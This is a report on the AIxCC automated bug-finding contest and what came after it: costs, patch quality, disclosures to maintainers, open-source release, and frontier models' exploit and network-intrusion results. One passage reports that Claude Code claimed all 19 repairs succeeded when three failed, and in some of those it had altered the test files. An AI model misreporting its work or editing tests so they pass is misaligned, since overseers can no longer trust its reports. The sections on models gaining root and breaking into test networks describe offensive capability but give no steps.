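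These baselines come from people with a stake in the contest. Zhang and colleagues include members of the teams behind Atlantis, FuzzingBrain and Lacrosse, and staff of Kudu Dynamics, a contractor that helped run the final. ARPA-H, which co-sponsored the contest, funded the work, and Team Atlanta contributed a gift. The researchers, not the projects' maintainers, judged the patches. Still, several of their findings are unflattering to their own side. For example, ordinary fuzzing found more than half the planted flaws, and the Atlantis agent had the higher error rate. The paper was also reviewed at USENIX Security, a leading conference, and was a runner-up for its distinguished paper award, according to Georgia Tech.

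### Specialised patchers against a general coding agent

In *A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching* (March 2026), Xu, Sheng and colleagues, from the university group behind FuzzingBrain, tested whether patching needs a purpose-built system. They took 19 Java tasks from the contest's delta scans and gave each patcher the source code, the change that introduced the flaw, a proof of the flaw and the project's tests. The scored final had only nine Java delta scans, so at least ten of the tasks came from elsewhere in the contest.

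They compared a fixed sequence of steps, a single agent that chose its own steps, a group of specialised agents, and Claude Code. Each of the first three designs ran with two models:

| Design | Fixed with GPT-5 | Fixed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed sequence | 12 of 19 | 10 of 19 |
| Single agent | 12 of 19 | 13 of 19 |
| Several agents | 13 of 19 | 8 of 19 |
| Claude Code | not tested | 16 of 19 |

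With the same model, the number of repairs ranged from eight to 16, so the software around a model can matter a great deal. Specialisation did not help here. Claude Code could write and run its own scripts to explore a project, while the purpose-built agents had to use the tools the researchers had given them. Working this way used more tokens (word fragments), between about 100,000 and 370,000 for each successful repair, against roughly 4,000 to 72,000 for the single agent with GPT-5.

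Claude Code reported success on all 19 tasks, but the researchers reran the tests and found three failures, in which the patched program failed its tests or the agent had changed the test files. In one case, an infinite loop in the coordination software ZooKeeper, Claude Code stopped after its first attempt without trying the fix against every proof of the flaw. The group of agents running on GPT-5 fixed it.

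The gap between 16 and 13 is small for 19 tasks. A patch counted as a repair if it passed automatic tests. In the other study, 20 bad Claude Code patches passed tests of this kind, so all the scores in the table may be too high.

Whether a system can patch a flaw seems to depend as much on the distance between the crash and its cause as on the system's design. The patching system described in *Prism* (2026) fixed 77 of 92 flaws from the contest. It fixed 13 of the 21 flaws (62%) where the place that needed fixing did not appear in the crash report's list of active functions, and 64 of the other 71 (90%).

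### What the results cost

DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per "competition task". Carney defined this as the cost of one success, meaning a proof, a patch, a SARIF verdict or a bundle. Finding and fixing a single flaw could therefore count as three successes. The teams spent about $359,000 in total on computing and language models, or roughly $6,600 for each distinct planted flaw they found and $8,300 for each one they patched.

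Even as a cost per success, $152 is hard to reconcile with the other figures. It implies about 2,360 successes, but the tables in Zhang and colleagues' paper add up to only about 430 without duplicates, which would cost about $830 each. DARPA may have counted repeated proofs of the same flaw. Lacrosse alone submitted more than 1,200 of these.

The $6,600 figure overstates what a single user would pay, because seven teams searched for the same flaws. Dividing each system's total bill, including patching, by its number of accepted proofs gives about $940 for RoboDuck, $1,400 for Buttercup and $2,400 for Atlantis. These figures exclude the $2 million each finalist received to develop its system and the time a maintainer would need to review the output. DARPA's comparison with bug bounties, which range from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars, is also uneven, because a bounty pays for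 a real, previously unreported flaw.

Language models accounted for only $82,000 of total spending. Teams that spent more on models generally scored higher, but this doesn't show that spending more raises the score, because a system that crashes stops both using models and earning points.

### How well the contest measures ability

The organisers wrote most of the flaws themselves, and the systems' success rate on these planted flaws may not carry over to real vulnerabilities. A planted flaw might stand out from the code around it, or a system might find it by comparing the project with its public version. AIxCC banned that comparison, along with attempts to recognise the organisers' coding style. The systems also found real vulnerabilities during the final, but nobody knows how many the projects contained, so a success rate can be calculated only for the planted flaws.

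Easy targets raised the discovery rate. In some projects, including shadowsocks-libev, the organisers deliberately made most of the flaws easy for fuzzers to trigger because they wanted to test patching and the handling of duplicates. This was reasonable for a contest, but OSS-Fuzz would probably catch many such flaws without any new system. For projects that OSS-Fuzz already covers, the systems' record on flaws beyond the reach of ordinary fuzzing (22 of 29 found) is a better guide to what they add than their overall record (54 of 63).

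The supplied harnesses limit the result more seriously. Writing a harness means working out which parts of a program an attacker can reach and how to feed them data, and in the scored challenges that work was already done. AIxCC's *Open Source Archive* now includes SHERPA, a separate tool that generates harnesses automatically. The final did not test whether the seven systems could do as well with generated harnesses, so its success rates apply only to code that already has suitable harnesses.

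## Real vulnerabilities, later use and the risk of misuse

Every system in the final found at least one real vulnerability, but the published counts differ. In August 2025, DARPA announced 18 vulnerabilities, six in C code and 12 in Java, along with 11 patches. Zhang and colleagues later listed 25 across ten projects (ten in C and 15 in Java) and counted 12 as patched. Neither source explains the gap. DARPA announced its figure about a month after the scored round ended, so later checking may have confirmed more crashes as vulnerabilities or shown that some crashes attributed to one flaw came from several. The count of 25 is easier to check because the study lists each flaw by project and type of error.

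Most of the flaws would not let an outsider take over a machine. Thirteen were in the Java libraries PDFBox and Apache POI, and most of the Java flaws were stack overflows or memory exhaustion. A stack overflow happens in a Java program when its functions call one another so many times that it runs out of room to track them. An attacker may be able to use such flaws to crash a service by sending it a malicious document, but usually can't do more.

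Four of the C flaws were integer overflows, in which a calculation produces a number too large for the space reserved for it. Two were forced shutdowns and one was a memory leak. The last three, two in curl and one in Wireshark, were the kind of memory error that attackers can sometimes use to take control of a program. The study gives no severity ratings, so even these may be harmless in practice.

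According to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, all 11 announced patches were for Java flaws, and the systems wrote three of them without a proof. At that point the systems had no patch for any of the C flaws, though maintainers had independently found and fixed one of them.

### How the reports reached maintainers

Kudu Dynamics coordinated the disclosures with the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund (OSTIF), which arranges security reviews for open-source projects, and the security firm Ada Logics. *Hack to the Future*, Woeste's account from OSTIF, reports that Ada Logics received 27 candidate flaws and reproduced all of them. This third count doesn't match either of the others. The group wanted to send maintainers only bugs it had confirmed, and several of its reports included a patch written by one of the systems.

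Some of the reproducible crashes were not security problems. Apache POI's maintainers, for instance, warn users to expect any kind of exception (a Java error that interrupts a program) when processing documents, so they don't treat a document that causes one as an attack. OSS-Fuzz had already found another of the flaws, but the project hadn't fixed it.

Projects had fixed some of the other flaws before Ada Logics tested them. Woeste thinks this is because the contest teams had already given the projects their harnesses, which exposed the same bugs. If so, finding the flaws depended largely on having a harness, and ordinary fuzzing with one could find at least some of the real flaws.

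The number of flaws fixed because of the contest is unclear. Zhang and colleagues state that all of them reached maintainers and that work on the unpatched ones continued. Woeste gives no total for fixes and names six affected projects, which contain only ten of the 25 flaws on the study's list. The other 15 are in PDFBox, POI, systemd and Wireshark. The real vulnerabilities are therefore good evidence that the systems can find bugs nobody planted, but weak evidence that the contest made the software much safer.

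### From contest code to usable tools

Four teams published their systems on the day of the results, and DARPA confirms that all seven finalists' systems are now available under open-source licences. DARPA and ARPA-H also set aside $1.4 million, up to $200,000 per team, for finalists who applied their systems to software relevant to critical infrastructure. Cybersecurity Dive reports that by the end of this phase in March 2026, the teams had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and the database SQLite, and had earned $830,000. That averages exactly $10,000 per vulnerability, although the outlet describes $10,000 as the limit per project.

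Infrastructure operators were slower to take part. Theori told Cybersecurity Dive that it had signed agreements with fewer than five of them. Some thought their own security staff were sufficient, and others wanted help but couldn't get permission. Trail of Bits did help the US health department look for flaws in medical devices, but it had to build a new system for the job because device firmware usually comes as compiled code and the contest systems worked from source code.

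Outsiders also had trouble running the released systems. *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, March 2026) describes all seven as "largely unusable outside their original teams". The teams had built them for the contest's cloud set-up, which the organisers had since shut down. Atlantis needed more than 20 virtual machines and 42 terabytes of storage. Each system was also built as a single unit, so nobody could combine one system's fuzzer with another's patcher. The judgement is a little harsh, because the same paper notes that Buttercup, RoboDuck and FuzzingBrain had standalone versions by then and Artiphishell had a guide to running it locally.

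Many of the study's researchers belonged to Team Atlanta, and they were presenting their own remedy, OSS-CRS. This framework runs cyber reasoning systems on an ordinary machine, caps each system's spending on language models, and passes seeds, proofs and patches between them. It accepts any of the more than 1,000 projects already set up for OSS-Fuzz. Moving Atlantis's three bug finders to the framework took about eight person-days in total, and the researchers left out some parts, including concolic execution.

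Atlantis's developers then ran it on eight projects for up to 24 hours each, using 16 processor cores and a $50 model budget per run. It found ten previously unknown bugs, three of them of high severity. When the developers wrote up the results, maintainers had fixed three bugs, confirmed another and not yet responded about the other six. The trial was small and the developers were testing their own system, but it shows that Atlantis can find real bugs on far less than its contest budget.

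The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), part of the Linux Foundation, took over OSS-CRS in April 2026 and also hosts FuzzingBrain. Diecks (2026) reports in *From AIxCC to OpenSSF* that Team Atlanta had by then used OSS-CRS to find 25 vulnerabilities in 16 projects. Woeste adds that maintainers had fixed nine of these and confirmed eight more. FuzzingBrain's team found 62 in 26 projects, of which maintainers confirmed 43 and fixed 36. These totals probably overlap with the 83 from the prize scheme, so the figures shouldn't be added together. These vulnerabilities are better evidence of practical value than the flaws from the final, because the projects' maintainers judged them.

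These results still came mostly from the people who had built the systems. OpenSSF's *Meeting Notes* (2026) for April record that OSS-CRS now included the bug-finding parts of all the finalists' systems. But the developers had to add a way to sort and check findings before using it routinely on real projects, and they were waiting for a cloud account to work on remote deployment. By July, OpenSSF's working group was comparing OSS-CRS unfavourably with general bug-finding agents, which can choose their own targets, resume earlier work and look for the same mistake across many projects.

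### What a report costs a maintainer

On 1 February 2026 the curl project stopped paying for vulnerability reports. *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, by curl's lead developer (Stenberg, 2026), describes submissions in which a language model had invented everything, including the faulty function, the crash and the debugger output. Maintainers had to investigate each one before rejecting it.

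A proof of vulnerability deals well with this problem, because a maintainer can run the input and put the report off if nothing happens. By October, though, fabrications were rare, and curl's problem was the large number of accurate reports, often from several people about the same flaw. Stenberg considers the tools very good at finding bugs but still weak at judging which ones matter for security. Each report takes hours or days to assess, and the better ones take longer.

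A proof doesn't settle whether a crash is a security problem, as the POI reports showed. A patch may also save less time than the contest's scoring suggests. Stenberg complains that reports rarely include fixes, but says a fix is usually quick once the team has confirmed the flaw. Other projects may benefit more from patches. Chin and colleagues cite maintainers of the video software FFmpeg, who criticised Google for reporting valid bugs without patches.

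A patch saves a maintainer work only if the maintainer can trust it. Diecks describes a review of 630 AI-written patches in which human reviewers found 20–40% semantically incorrect. The problem persists in newer models. *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, reports a low rate of complete repairs when ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 were tested on six serious and complicated real flaws. The patches often closed only some of the routes to a flaw or changed what the program did. Six hard cases can't establish a general failure rate, but a maintainer would be unwise to accept such patches without reviewing them.

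It helps more to check findings before they reach a project, as OSTIF did after the contest. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a 2026 pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked, private reports for six projects. This moves the work of checking to someone else, who has to pay for it. Stenberg quotes an example from Contrast Security, which sells security tools, in which a $315 scan produced 3,560 findings that cost $128,000 to review at half an hour each.

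### Whether the tools favour attack or defence

A newly found flaw is useful to both attackers and defenders. To turn it into a working attack, an attacker has to control what the program does when it crashes and get past the protections around it. The contest did not test this, or breaking into a network. For defenders, it tested only the first step, which is writing a patch. They then have to get a maintainer to review and release the patch, and wait for users to install it.

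Automation can therefore speed up most of the attacker's work, while the defender still has to wait for other people. Releasing a patch also shows attackers where the flaw was, and anyone who hasn't installed the patch remains exposed. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can build working attacks from such public clues. If he is right, projects gain less from keeping a flaw secret while they prepare a fix, and they have to release fixes faster.

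Zhang and colleagues defend open release by arguing that the systems repair flaws as well as find them, so defenders can fix problems before attackers exploit them. Maintainers also get a head start because they can scan a change before it reaches users. The contest results support this second point, since the systems' advantage over ordinary fuzzing was clearest in reviews of recent changes. But these advantages don't help projects whose maintainers have no time to run the systems or read their output, and attackers can use the bug-finding part alone.

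One argument against release is that attackers can read the same open-source code. They don't have to write clear reports or persuade a maintainer, and one flaw in outdated software may be enough for them. Nick Reese, a former US homeland security official, told Cybersecurity Dive that the tools could also give attackers an advantage.

In 2025 there was a good answer to this concern. The systems went no further than triggering a crash, and a group skilled enough to rebuild one without the contest's cloud could probably have built its own. This answer is weaker now because OSS-CRS makes the systems easier for everyone to run, and general-purpose models can go well beyond a crash. But with those models available, withholding the seven systems would deny a capable attacker much less than in 2025. Release still looks like the better choice, mainly because volunteer projects are less able than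 well-funded attackers to pay for an alternative.

### What general-purpose models could do by late 2026

In November 2026, OpenAI described a system that finds flaws, works out how to exploit them and writes patches. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* reports that, in one run on the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, the system validated and generated patches for 948 vulnerabilities that would let someone with limited access to a machine gain more control over it. The run cost $1.2 million in model use, which Kovacs (2026) puts at about $1,280 per flaw in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws*. Kovacs also reports that the agents used an unreleased model and built working attacks that gave them full control.

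That price is in the same range as the top three contest systems' spending per accepted proof, which includes patching. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI's figure covers only model use and the targets were different. Still, the contest systems produced a repeatable crash and sometimes a patch, mostly for planted flaws, while OpenAI got a working attack on a real flaw.

Models have also become much better at breaking into simulated networks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a test network called The Last Ones, which requires a 32-step attack that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack. According to AISI, a later version succeeded in six of ten attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three of ten.

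After The Last Ones, a small, weakly defended network, AISI built Zero Energy, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published in December, reports that both OpenAI models broke in without human help on every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, the fastest of which took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing.

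AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against cyber misuse, so the public couldn't expect the same help from the released versions. Thesis9 adds that no security team was watching the network and that a set-up error gave the model a head start. The result doesn't show that the model could break into a well-defended company, but the improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol is hard to dismiss. The testing company Irregular, which worked with OpenAI, found a similar improvement on different tasks. Its paper *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges based on real systems, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

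The evidence on whether patching is keeping up with new findings is mixed. OpenAI says maintainers are moving quickly to patch the kernel flaws. But large companies pay many of the kernel's developers, and most projects have far less support. Zorz (2026), in *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*, reports a Linux Foundation survey in which maintainers of large projects ranked burnout as their top concern. Stenberg lists more than two dozen projects struggling with security reports and expects backlogs to grow, because the number of reports is rising faster than the number of maintainers. He also notes that new findings tend to be less serious and that the tools are uncovering bugs that already existed, so he expects the reports to slow eventually.
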